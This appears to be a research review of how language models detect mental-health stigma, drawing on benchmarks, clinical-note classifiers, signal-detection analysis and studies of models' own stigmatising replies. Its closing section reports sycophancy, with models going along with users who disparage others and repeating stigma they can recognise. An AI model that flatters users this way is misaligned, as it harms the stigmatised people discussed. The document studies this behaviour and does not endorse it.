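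The benchmark provides limited evidence about kindly meant remarks, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose many of the texts because language models had flagged them as possibly stigmatising or given them conflicting labels. The harmless texts therefore include many hard cases, and the classifiers might do better on ordinary posts. Second, few of the 87 stigmatising texts minimise an illness or are condescending, and none is coercive. The benchmark covers stigma in general, including mockery and disgust, so the interviews are better evidence about politeness.

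Still, two of the benchmark's texts show how tone and stigma can come apart. In one Reddit post, the writer is looking forward to going somewhere they had avoided out of shame about their drinking, and wishes everyone a good day. The annotators labelled it as self-stigma. A news excerpt describes pupils "lashing out" during a national mental-health crisis, and the annotators labelled it harmless because it explains the behaviour as an unmet need. A sentiment classifier would be likely to get both wrong. (Baes and colleagues present them as errors by language models and don't give their sentiment scores.)

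Measuring sentiment toward the illness rather than the sentiment of the whole text doesn't solve this problem. Someone can call schizophrenia a terrible illness out of sympathy for the people who have it, or speak lightly of depression because they don't think it is serious.

### Similarity of meaning

A detector could also compare texts by meaning, using embeddings. If stigmatising remarks had similar meanings, it could flag any text whose embedding was close to those of known examples.

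Meng and colleagues' plot of embeddings doesn't test this idea, because it compares GPT-4o's errors with its correct answers, and each group contains both stigmatising and harmless snippets. The fine-tuned RoBERTa model's labels matched the annotators' on more than four fifths of the test snippets, so the text contains enough information to predict most of the labels, even if overall similarity doesn't reveal it.

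Baes and colleagues tested whether stigmatising language can be detected by its similarity to example sentences. For each type of stigma, they assembled at least ten stigmatising sentences, mostly from questionnaires, and at least ten harmless ones. They combined the embeddings of the stigmatising sentences into one prototype and those of the harmless sentences into another, then gave each benchmark text the label of the nearer prototype. This method had significantly lower recall than prompting a Gemini model and was especially poor at distinguishing public, structural, associative and self-stigma.

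Part of the failure may come from how the researchers made the prototypes. They wrote many of the harmless sentences by negating or rephrasing stigmatising ones. "I would rent a room to Harry" and "I would not rent a room to Harry" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close together. Both sentences are also unlike a long Reddit post. Averaging every type of stigma into a single point loses more detail. A classifier trained on the embeddings might do better.

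Condescension poses a more basic difficulty for methods that compare text with example sentences. Baes and colleagues illustrate it with "I would feel sympathy for Harry", adapted from the Attribution Questionnaire, but any sincerely sympathetic text would resemble that sentence. If the stigma lies in an assumption that the person is less capable, similarity to a sentence that doesn't mention the assumption can't reveal it.

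### Why clinical notes look easier

Some stigma detectors report much higher scores. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B to find stigmatising language about addiction in intensive-care notes. It reached 97.2 per cent accuracy, although it is a small model by current standards. The way the researchers made their labels explains much of the difference:

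1. They searched about 2.1 million notes for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, such as "addict" and "drunk". This produced 42,641 notes.
2. They applied rules about quotation marks, the speaker and the surrounding words, and an addiction specialist reviewed cases that the rules didn't settle. A note that quoted a patient as feeling "stinking drunk" counted as harmless, for example. They labelled 38,552 of the notes stigmatising and 4,089 harmless.
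3. They added about 34,500 random notes that contained none of the listed terms, and labelled all of them harmless.

This procedure labels a note "harmless" if it contains no listed term, even if the doctor wrote that the patient "needs to be taught how to live without drink". The labels also reflect vocabulary more than attitude. The most frequent terms were "etoh abuse" (alcohol abuse) and "alcohol abuse", and alcohol abuse was an official diagnosis in the United States when doctors wrote these notes, between 2001 and 2012.

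Simply flagging every note that contained a listed term would therefore have worked well. Of the 11,586 test notes, 6,889 contained a listed term and 5,316 were labelled stigmatising, so this rule would have classified about 86 per cent of notes correctly. Using the totals for the whole dataset, which don't quite match the test counts, the figure would be about 95 per cent. The paper's own keyword baseline did much worse, perhaps because it compared single words with the list and so could miss phrases.

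The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for stigmatising and harmless notes. The prompted model is the same Llama-3 8B without fine-tuning, with the guidelines on stigmatising terms in its prompt.

| Test notes | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Keyword baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.680 |
| Only notes with a listed term | 0.896 | 0.690 | 0.340 |
| Another hospital system, half stigmatising | 0.978 | – | 0.849 |
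| Another hospital system, natural mix | 0.759 | – | 0.699 |

The second row best tests judgement, because every note contains a listed term and the model has to use the context. The fine-tuned model still did well there, so it had learned more than the list. But it learned how clinicians use the listed terms, which is a different skill from recognising a slight in a sentence without them.

The last row shows how the model performed when stigmatising notes were rare, at 0.72 per cent of 288,130 notes from the University of Wisconsin. The model labelled nearly all the harmless notes correctly, so a macro F1 of 0.759 implies an F1 of roughly 0.52 for the stigmatising ones. Judging by its accuracy on the balanced sample, it found at least 95 per cent of the stigmatising notes, so only a little over a third of the notes it flagged can have been stigmatising.

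Sethi and colleagues argue that their models can also recognise stigmatising language outside the guidelines. The addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the fine-tuned model's false alarms and judged 10 of them to be stigmatising. However, one of the paper's two examples of a new phrase, "alcoholic cirrhosis", also appears in its table of the most common stigmatising terms in the labelled data. The specialist read only notes that a model had flagged, so the review can't show how much stigmatising language outside the guidelines the models missed.

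Other clinical studies also start from a word list but depend on it less. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used 5,043 sentences that an earlier team had extracted because they contained words such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". Annotators then decided whether each sentence, in context, portrayed the patient's behaviour negatively. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 0.93. Because the list didn't determine the labels, the score is good evidence that models can judge a suspicious word in context, but the dataset included no sentences without such a word.

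Results are worse when the labels come from expert judgement of the notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested small Llama models, without fine-tuning, on 3,643 notes. Its definition of stigma includes subtle signs, such as quotation marks that express disbelief. One of its paraphrased examples contrasts a patient who "refused to cooperate again" with one who "declined the procedure" after a discussion of its risks.

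The most accurate set-up, an 8-billion-parameter model with six examples in its prompt, classified 70.2 per cent of the notes correctly. It flagged 94.1 per cent of the stigmatising notes but passed only 47.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Without examples, the same model flagged less than a fifth of the stigmatising notes and passed nearly all the harmless ones. The examples seem mainly to have made it more likely to flag notes. Based on the published counts, its best macro F1 is about 0.69, the same as the prompted model's in Sethi and colleagues' study once every note contained a listed term. The datasets differ too much for this match to be strong evidence, but it does suggest that clinical language isn't inherently easy to classify.

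### A detector that failed outside the interviews

A model trained on expert labels may not learn a general idea of stigma either. Baes and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on Meng and colleagues' interviews, with the seven types of stigma merged into one label. They then tested it on their own news excerpts and Reddit posts.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
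|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Interviews | 91.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 0.911 |
| Interviews | News and Reddit | 30.6% | 16.5% | 67.8% | 0.266 |
| Interviews, then news and Reddit | News and Reddit | 75.5% | 32.1% | 28.7% | 0.303 |
| News and Reddit | News and Reddit | 75.3% | 32.1% | 29.9% | 0.310 |

The second row corresponds to 59 correct flags, 28 misses and 298 false alarms. The model flagged 68 per cent of the stigmatising texts and 78 per cent of the harmless ones, so a flagged text was, if anything, slightly more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

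Baes and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial cues, such as evaluative talk about mental illness. In the interviews, every participant gives an opinion about someone with depression, and 46 per cent of the snippets are stigmatising. News articles and Reddit posts often discuss an illness without judging anyone who has it.

Nova's replies may be an even simpler cue in the interviews. When a participant gave a very short answer to a question about behaviour, such as renting to Avery, the chatbot asked about possible consequences if the answer seemed stigmatising and about reasons if it didn't. It also restated participants' views, as in "I understand your fears about Avery's unpredictability." If the training text included Nova's turns, a model could have learned to predict the label partly from them. The cue isn't perfect, because the annotators sometimes labelled an answer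 as stigmatising after Nova had treated it as accepting. It could still have helped the fine-tuned RoBERTa model do so well on the interviews, but it would be useless on a news article.

Differences in labelling must also cause some of the drop. Meng and colleagues' codebook sets a lower threshold for stigma than Baes and colleagues' rules, so even a model that had learned the codebook perfectly would raise false alarms on the news and Reddit texts.

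Further training on the news and Reddit texts stopped the model from flagging too many texts, but it then found fewer than 30 per cent of the stigmatising ones. It did no better than a model that had not been trained on the interviews. Both had an F1 of about 0.31 or less, the score a program would get by flagging every text. There were only 87 stigmatising examples, and some were held back for testing in each round, so both models may have had too few to learn from.

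## Do newer language models miss too much or flag too much?

Studies published in 2026 found errors in both directions. Most models flagged far too many news excerpts and Reddit posts, but in the interviews about Avery, two models missed about half of the stigmatising answers when given a plain yes-or-no question. These results conflict less than they seem to, because how often a model flags text depends heavily on the prompt, and the two sets of annotators used different thresholds for what counts as stigmatising.

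### Four models and five prompts

Baes and colleagues ran their models in May 2026 and published the results in October. Each of their 470 texts mentions one of six conditions: ADHD, alcoholism, autism, borderline personality disorder, depression or schizophrenia. Of these texts, 249 are news excerpts from American articles published from 2010 to 2025, and the annotators labelled 38 of them stigmatising. The other 221 are Reddit posts from 2012 to 2022, and the annotators labelled 49 of them stigmatising.

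Besides Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers switched off Claude's extended reasoning but let the other three reason before answering, so Claude's results may understate what it can do. Newer models have come out since May, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published results for them on this benchmark.

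Each model judged every text with five prompts:

- The bare prompt asked only whether the text contained stigma.
- The definition prompt added Link and Phelan's definition, shortened to one sentence.
- The examples prompt instead gave ten sentences that contain stigma, such as "The schizophrenic was taken into custody."
- A fourth prompt combined the definition and the examples.
- The last prompt added the decision rules for when to answer "yes" and when to answer "no".

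Each cell of the table below shows the number of misses out of 87 stigmatising texts, then the number of false alarms out of 383 harmless ones. The paper gives these counts for only two of Claude's runs. The rest are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 30 / 127 | 12 / 192 | 23 / 102 | 57 / 82 |
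| Definition | 40 / 102 | 24 / 121 | 28 / 97 | 35 / 141 |
| Examples | 38 / 92 | 10 / 155 | 22 / 134 | 37 / 127 |
| Definition and examples | 40 / 86 | 18 / 140 | 25 / 127 | 38 / 131 |
| Definition, examples and rules | 56 / 47 | 22 / 135 | 39 / 87 | 44 / 94 |

With the bare prompt, GPT-5.5 found 86 per cent of the stigmatising texts but also flagged half of the harmless ones, so only 28 per cent of its flags were right. DeepSeek found only 35 per cent of the stigmatising texts with the same prompt, yet it still raised many false alarms, and only 27 per cent of its flags were right.

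False alarms outnumbered misses in 19 of the 20 runs. The exception, Claude with the rules, was also the most precise run, but only 40 per cent of its flags were right. No run matched the 81 per cent accuracy of a program that flags nothing.

### How the rules moved Claude's threshold

Claude's false alarms fell from 102 with the definition prompt to 47 with the prompt that had rules, while its misses rose from 40 to 56. Some of this change came from the examples, which the definition prompt lacked. Compared more fairly, with the prompt that had both the definition and the examples, the rules removed 39 false alarms and added 16 misses.

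Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, helps to interpret this. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies it to language models asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Suppose a model internally rates how stigmatising each text is, and answers "yes" whenever the rating is high enough. Its answers then depend on its sensitivity, which is how well the ratings separate stigmatising texts from harmless ones, and its threshold, which is how high a rating must be for the model to answer "yes". Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, even if sensitivity stays the same.

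Both can be estimated from recall (H) and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of harmless texts the model flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). Zero means that the model does no better than guessing.
- Threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A positive value means that the model leans towards "no".

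For Claude, the calculation goes as follows:

1. With the bare prompt, H is 57/87, or 0.655, and F is 127/383, or 0.332. The z values are 0.40 and −0.44, so d′ is about 0.8 and c is about 0.
2. With the rules, H is 31/87, or 0.356, and F is 47/383, or 0.123. The z values are −0.37 and −1.16, so d′ is again about 0.8, but c has risen to about 0.8.

Claude became much more reluctant to say "yes" but no better at recognising stigma. The same calculation for all four models gives these results:

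| Model | d′, bare | d′, rules | c, bare | c, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With only 87 stigmatising texts, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the changes for Gemini and DeepSeek could be chance. None of these values is high. A model with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold would judge about 69 per cent of each kind of text correctly.

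Adding the rules to the definition and examples raised accuracy for all four models, although for GPT-5.5 the gain was a single text. Baes and colleagues conclude that the rules improved detection. But four fifths of the texts are harmless, so almost any model that flags too much will become more accurate by flagging less. F1, which ignores harmless texts that a model correctly leaves unflagged, fell for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini and rose slightly for DeepSeek. Gemini with the bare prompt had the highest F1 in the experiment, 0.51.

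Written instructions can reduce both misses and false alarms, instead of trading one for the other. Meng and colleagues' codebook did this for GPT-4o on the interviews, probably in part by explaining misleading label names, which a plain question about stigma doesn't have.

It is unclear why the 2026 models say "yes" so readily. Companies train their models to be careful about harmful content, which might lower the models' threshold for flagging anything that resembles prejudice. Baes and colleagues mention safeguards as a possible cause but say that their experiments can't establish this. Research on other judgements is mixed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions mainly shifts its threshold and leaves its sensitivity almost unchanged. Laubrock found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant reduced sensitivity, on average,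 when models judged who wrote a text. The same kind of training improved some models' judgements of whether negated statements were true. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after this training to find out how it affects judgements of stigma.

### The opposite error on the interviews

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model read Avery's story and an interview snippet, then answered 1 if the snippet contained stigma toward mental illness and 0 if it didn't. Xu and Hu repeated the question 30 times for each snippet and took the majority answer.

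Both models missed far more stigmatising snippets than they wrongly flagged. GPT-4o found 47 per cent of the stigmatising snippets, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. Qwen found 55 per cent, and 93 per cent of its flags were correct. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with the 829 snippets in Meng and colleagues' test set, which would mean 207 misses and 11 false alarms.

When Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight labels and an example of each, it missed 24 stigmatising snippets and wrongly flagged 279 harmless ones. Both tests used GPT-4o and apparently the same snippets. The versions of the model may have differed slightly, but a difference this large in the results must come mostly from the prompt. Calling a model "too lenient" or "too strict" about stigma therefore makes little sense without describing the prompt.

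The annotators' thresholds also differ, since Meng and colleagues' codebook counts milder remarks as stigma than Baes and colleagues' rules do. The same model, with a threshold between the two, would seem to miss too much on the interviews and flag too much on the news and Reddit texts. A direct test would ask the same models the same question about both collections. Baes and colleagues ran their four prompted models only on their own texts, and Xu and Hu ran theirs only on the interviews.

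Xu and Hu also translated the task into Chinese. Recall fell to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and 44 per cent for Qwen, while precision barely changed. They describe this as a more conservative threshold, which fits Qwen's results. A stricter threshold should also have reduced GPT-4o's false alarms, but going by the published scores, these rose from 11 to 13. The translation may have made stigma harder for GPT-4o to recognise, perhaps because some hints in the English wording were lost. There were too few false alarms to tell which explanation is right.

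### Which texts the models get wrong

Baes and colleagues graded their texts as easy, moderate or hard by how much the annotators disagreed and how confident they were. They then counted how many of the 20 model-prompt combinations got each text wrong. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the mean error rate multiplied by the number of texts.

| Difficulty for annotators | Texts | Mean error rate | Median error rate | Share of all errors |
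|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 232 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 38% |
| Moderate | 190 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 46% |
| Hard | 48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 17% |

Models did worse on texts that people found harder, and on the hard texts they did no better than chance. But hard texts account for only a sixth of the errors, and easy texts for more than a third, so Baes and colleagues go too far in saying that the errors were concentrated in the cases that annotators deliberated over most.

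Most of the easy texts caused few errors, but a minority must have caused errors in most of the models, since the mean is much higher than the low median. Those texts would be the most useful to study because people found the answer fairly obvious, but the paper doesn't identify them.

Accuracy also depended on the illness. Averaged over the five prompts, Claude correctly classified 91 per cent of the texts on depression but only 56 per cent of those on schizophrenia. With the definition and examples, it flagged 48 of the 78 schizophrenia texts, but only 16 of those 48 were stigmatising. Adding the rules cut its false alarms on these texts from 32 to 11 but raised its misses from 6 to 12. Baes and colleagues suspect that Claude was reacting to talk of risk, danger or severe symptoms, which is common in writing about schizophrenia whether or not the writer is prejudiced.

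Only 4 of the 79 texts about depression, Avery's illness, are stigmatising, and none of those 4 is a news excerpt. Claude found all four with the bare prompt but also raised 12 false alarms. With the rules, it found one of the four and raised one false alarm. Four texts are far too few to give a reliable recall for depression.

Many false alarms involved posts about negative subjects. In one post, someone asks how long cannabis stays in the body and whether it could lead to schizophrenia. At least one model flagged this as stigmatising, although the writer doesn't judge people with the illness.

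Other false alarms are easier to defend. One post compares people with borderline personality disorder to someone who feels cornered and lashes out, and adds that they can use what they know about their loved ones against them. The annotators labelled it harmless, and Baes and colleagues call it a difficult case. But the study's rules count attributing a negative trait to people with a condition as stigma, and the post describes a whole group as dangerous to their loved ones. A model that flags it is arguably applying the rules correctly.

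The missed texts tend to be calm in tone, and the stigma often appears in someone's account of their own life. All three examples that Baes and colleagues print are of this kind, and none is a well-meant remark by a bystander. Two are the posts by the recovering drinker and by the writer whose family dismisses their ADHD. In the third, two autistic adults who rely on daily support worry that funding decisions will overlook disabled people again. The annotators counted this third text as stigma because it describes exclusion by institutions.

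### How little the benchmark holds of well-meant stigma

The benchmark contains few such remarks. Nine of its 470 texts minimise or trivialise an illness, eight are condescending, one expresses social distance and none is coercive. Because a text can have more than one label, these categories cover at most 18 texts.

Baes and colleagues don't report how many of the condescending or minimising texts each model flagged. Even if they did, the counts would give only a rough estimate of each model's recall. A model that found 13 of 17 such texts would have a measured recall of 76 per cent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 50 and 93 per cent.

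A low threshold also does not guarantee that a model catches kindly meant stigma. If a model judges stigma largely by negative subject matter, lowering the threshold will mostly make it flag more grim but harmless texts, such as news about a mental-health crisis. It might still miss a cheerful "you can beat this if you want to". GPT-5.5 could then flag half of all harmless texts and still miss many of the remarks about Avery. The missed examples are consistent with this idea, but there are too few relevant texts to test it.

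### Polite stigma written by AI

SDARE-Bench, which Fong and colleagues published in September 2026, contains far more examples of these patterns. Among its single-speaker messages, 108 carry the label "patronising pity" and 197 carry "coercive treatment". AI models wrote all of them, in a process with five main steps:

1. The researchers took everyday activities from an American survey of how people spend their time. Three AI models chose the activities in which stigma could plausibly arise, and matched them with characteristics from a list of 93 that attract stigma.
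2. For each item, the researchers drew a stereotype, a prejudice, a form of discrimination and a role for the speaker at random. Smaller AI models turned these into an outline and could drop labels that didn't fit.
3. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text from the outline, with instructions to keep the stigma subtle and indirect. They also wrote harmless texts for comparison.
4. Five tools for detecting harmful content checked the results, including OpenAI's moderation model, Detoxify and ShieldGemma. The researchers removed anything that one of the tools flagged.
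5. Two psychologists rated 100 items for quality and for how well they matched their labels. A Llama model then rated all the items on the same scale, and the researchers kept those that scored well enough.

The result was 1,138 messages, each from one person to an AI assistant, and 1,388 conversations, each among four people. The five tools had removed only 46 messages and 21 conversations. This supports the view that general harm filters let polite stigma through, although the models that wrote the texts had been told to be polite. Dutta, Magu and Kim (2026), in *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, also found that common moderation tools often miss subtle discrimination in models' own replies.

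In one message, a user is at a homeowners' meeting about a new online payment system. One of "the older board members" keeps asking about login security, and the user wants to know how to shut down his questions. The outline for the message specifies a stereotype of incompetence and a prejudice of anger. A reader could also see ordinary impatience with a slow meeting. The benchmark takes its answers from the outlines, so a model that answers "no stigma" is marked wrong whichever reading is right.

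The eight open models in the test, most of which date from 2024 or 2025, averaged 69 per cent accuracy when judging whether a single message contains stigma. A program that always answered "yes" would score 68 per cent, because 777 of the 1,138 messages are stigmatising. In the group conversations, the models averaged 74 per cent, while the same program would score 82.

Accuracy varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model from 2025, was right about 89 per cent of the messages and 98 per cent of the conversations, so the texts contain enough clues. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right about only 37 per cent of the conversations, making 873 errors. Only 254 conversations were harmless, so at least 619 of those errors were misses. The model therefore missed more than half of the 1,134 stigmatising conversations. Fong and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so it is impossible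 to say how many of the other models' errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

The models did worse at naming the prejudice. On average, they chose the right label for 48 per cent of the single messages, while always answering "none" would have been right for 40 per cent. For the type of discrimination, which includes coercive treatment, the figures are 52 and 37 per cent. There are no separate scores for patronising pity or coercion. Only about 80 of the 777 stigmatising messages concern depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, and many of the others concern things like old age, poverty or a criminal record.

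### When stigma is rare

A false-alarm rate matters more when most texts are harmless. Suppose GPT-5.5, using the full set of rules from Baes and colleagues, checked 10,000 posts, of which 2 per cent were stigmatising. Its false-alarm rate would apply to the 9,800 harmless posts, while its miss rate would apply to only 200.

1. There are 200 stigmatising posts. With a recall of 0.75, the model catches about 149 and misses 51.
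2. There are 9,800 harmless posts. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.35, the model wrongly flags about 3,450.
3. Of the roughly 3,600 flagged posts, about 4 per cent are stigmatising.

Claude has a stricter threshold, but with the same rules it would still wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless posts and catch about 71 of the 200 stigmatising ones, so about 6 per cent of its flags would be right. For half of GPT-5.5's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent with no loss of recall.

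Ordinary posts may be easier to classify than the ones in this test. Baes and colleagues began with a random sample, but about 85 per cent of it was harmless, so they used language models to find more stigmatising and borderline cases. In one round they chose texts on which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed, so at least one of those models had to be wrong about each text. This probably raised the false-alarm rates. But even if GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate on ordinary posts were half as high, only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct in this example.

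The 2 per cent is also only an assumption. The first random sample suggests that about 15 per cent of texts that mention one of the six conditions are stigmatising. If that were the rate among the 10,000 posts, about 27 per cent of GPT-5.5's flags would be right.

How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would remove thousands of harmless ones, including posts by people describing their own illness. A researcher collecting examples might be content to read 3,600 posts instead of 10,000 and find three quarters of the stigmatising ones. But someone measuring how common stigma is would find that the model flagged 36 per cent of posts when the true figure was 2 per cent. In principle, they could correct for known error rates, but if their estimate of the false-alarm rate were too low by a single percentage point, the corrected figure would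 still be more than 4 per cent.

Telling a model that stigma is rare could raise its threshold for flagging a text, but might raise it too far. Laubrock told models what share of the texts an AI had written, and most of the assistant models changed their answers by more than that share justified. If they responded the same way to a stated rate of stigma, a model told to expect 2 per cent could miss most of the cases it now finds.

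## Do models share the assumptions they fail to flag?

An interview participant said that Avery's problems "can be overcome if they want". A language model might not flag this remark because it shares the assumption, meaning only that its own answers and advice tend to rely on it. Models learn from human writing, much of which treats recovery as a matter of effort or people with an illness as fragile. A model that has learned to treat such an assumption as ordinary may not classify it as stigma.

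This hypothesis predicts that the assumptions a model misses in other people's remarks are the ones that appear in its own text, and that a model which relies on an assumption less will also miss it less. A model that missed assumptions it never makes, or reliably flagged ones it does make, would be evidence against the hypothesis. Baes and colleagues found over-flagging with short prompts, which fits the simplest version of the hypothesis badly because shared assumptions should produce misses rather than false alarms. But a model could flag too many grim news stories and still miss one kind of well-meant stigmatising remark.

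### What models write about people with a mental illness

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, adapted questions from a long-running American survey of stigma. They described a person to a model and asked, for example, how willing it would be to live next door to that person or work closely with them. The models, including the larger and newer ones of the time, expressed stigma toward people with mental-health conditions. Because a model has no neighbours, its answers can only show which attitudes it reproduces when asked.

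In April 2026, researchers at the therapy company BetterHelp extended this experiment to examine the reasoning that models write before they answer. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The original descriptions covered depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence and, as a control, everyday troubles. The researchers added bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. Each model answered 14 questions about each of the eight descriptions at three levels of education, giving 336 answers per model.

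In all eight models, the reasoning contained stigma more often than the final answers did. The more capable Claude models gave better final answers than the others, but their reasoning was no better. Asking for reasoning first made the final answers less stigmatising, so testing only those answers can make a model seem less stigmatising than its reasoning is.

Some of the models' reasoning resembles what participants said about Avery. The researchers call acceptance that depends on treatment "conditional acceptance". For example, one model was "probably unwilling" to work with a man who drank heavily "until he receives treatment and demonstrates stability". They call inclusion that still sets the person apart "benevolent othering". In their example, about a man with depression marrying into the family, a model reasoned that "the ethical stance opposes stigma, supporting inclusion". Another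 model wrote that a man with schizophrenia needed "treatment, not socializing", which takes a decision away from him, much as coercive phrasing does.

A reader could dispute several of these labels. The remark about the ethical stance scored 4 out of 5 for severity because it presents accepting the man as a virtue, when acceptance should be the normal response. But the model had been asked how willing it was to accept him, and a person who gave that reason might just be explaining their answer. In another case, the researchers counted it as stigma when a model said that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder", although they had written the description to portray someone with an eating disorder. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer.

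The researchers found no reasoning that fit two of their eight original categories. None presented mental illness as permanent, and none presented it as weakness or bad character, even though one question asked whether bad character might be the cause. This is a problem for the shared-assumption hypothesis, because blame was the kind of stigma that GPT-4o most often failed to recognise in the interviews. If models don't blame people for being ill, a shared belief in blame can't explain why they overlook it.

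However, GPT-4o was not one of the eight models. The evidence that some categories are empty also comes mainly from just 49 snippets of reasoning, which two clinicians kept after reviewing 100. A belief that appeared in 3 per cent of such snippets would be missing from more than one in five samples of that size.

### A language model as the judge

The BetterHelp researchers had too much reasoning to read themselves, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 tag it for stigma. This is a problem if models overlook stigma that they treat as ordinary, because Claude will overlook it too.

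Two clinicians checked the judge's tags on 100 examples. They accepted 98 tags, rejected 5 and found 9 missing, which gives a precision of 95 per cent, a recall of 92 per cent and an F1 of 0.93. No model scored close to this on the news excerpts and Reddit posts. Tagging a model's reasoning may be easier, since the reasoning often states outright what a polite speaker would leave unsaid. The judge also had a detailed list of categories with examples.

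The check was also lenient. The clinicians saw each tag with its highlighted words, proposed severity and an explanation before giving their own opinion. Approving a reasonable suggestion is easier than noticing that something is missing, so the real recall is probably lower. A severity score also counted as correct if it was within one point of the clinicians' score on the five-point scale.

Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own reasoning as well as that of the other models under test. It gave itself 18 tags for the descriptions of everyday troubles, against 40 to 58 for other models, and 21 for borderline personality disorder, against 25 to 37. It may reason more carefully about these people, but the shared-assumption hypothesis predicts the same result, because a judge should object to less in text that relies on its own assumptions. If every model judged all the models' reasoning, researchers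 could see whether each one is unusually lenient toward itself. The BetterHelp researchers tried Gemini 3 Pro as a judge on 30 examples, where it missed 6 of 33 tags, but they don't report which model's reasoning those tags came from.

### Recognising stigma and repeating it

SDARE-Bench allows a more direct comparison because Fong and colleagues also had the eight open models from the detection test reply to the same texts in one short paragraph, as an assistant would. Only a minority of the texts concern mental illness.

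To score the replies, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,392 of them that four experts had annotated. Its labels matched the experts' on whether stigma was present 91 per cent of the time. To check that the labels depended on the reply and not just the rest of the conversation, the researchers swapped harmless replies into 100 conversations. The share labelled stigmatising fell from 98 per cent to zero.

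| Model | Single messages: correct about stigma | Single messages: stigma in reply | Group conversations: correct about stigma | Group conversations: stigma in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 31% | 98% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 31% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 33% | 83% | 71% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 73% | 26% | 69% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 66% | 31% | 69% | 71% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
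| Mistral 7B | 55% | 34% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 33% | 37% | 70% |
| Mean | 69% | 31% | 74% | 69% |

These averages include replies to harmless texts, and those replies almost never contained stigma. When the text was stigmatising, about 45 per cent of replies to single messages and 85 per cent of replies to group conversations repeated or added to the stigma. Across all replies, the models actively objected to stigma in only 15 per cent of those to single messages and 5 per cent of those to group conversations.

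If shared assumptions caused the misses, the models that recognise the least stigma should also write the most of it. The results weakly fit this prediction, with a correlation of about −0.4 in both settings, but with eight models that could easily be chance. Recognition also ranges from 37 to 98 per cent across models in the group conversations, while the share of stigmatising replies ranges only from 65 to 74 per cent.

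DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how far apart the two abilities can be:

1. It judged 1,362 of the 1,388 group conversations correctly, so it was wrong about 26.
2. Its replies contained stigma in 904 conversations.
3. At most 3 of those replies were to harmless conversations, since the eight models together produced only 3 such replies.
4. So in at least 875 conversations, it identified the stigma when asked and repeated it when replying.

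Even if the classifier was wrong about 9 per cent of the replies, more than 700 of these cases would remain. The model can evidently identify an assumption as stigma and still write a reply that relies on it.

The model may well treat the assumption as ordinary until someone mentions stigma, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, and this would matter for chatbots that give advice. But it can't explain the misses in the interviews, because every prompt in those experiments mentioned stigma.

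### Siding with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever is asking, may explain the replies more simply than shared assumptions would. Moore and colleagues suspect it is why models encouraged delusional thinking in their therapy experiments.

Fong and colleagues' results for single messages, broken down by the user's role, support this explanation. When the user expressed stigma toward someone else, 69 per cent of the replies contained stigma, and when the user supported someone else's stigma, 64 per cent did. When the user was the target, only 13 per cent did. If a model's own assumptions were the main cause of stigma in its replies, it is hard to see why the rate would fall so sharply when the user is the target.

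Agreement with users doesn't explain all of these results, though. A model that simply agreed would have confirmed the low opinion of users who expressed stigma toward themselves, but only 25 per cent of the replies to those users contained stigma. The models seem to support the user's interests more than the user's opinions, reassuring users who put themselves down and helping those who disparage others.

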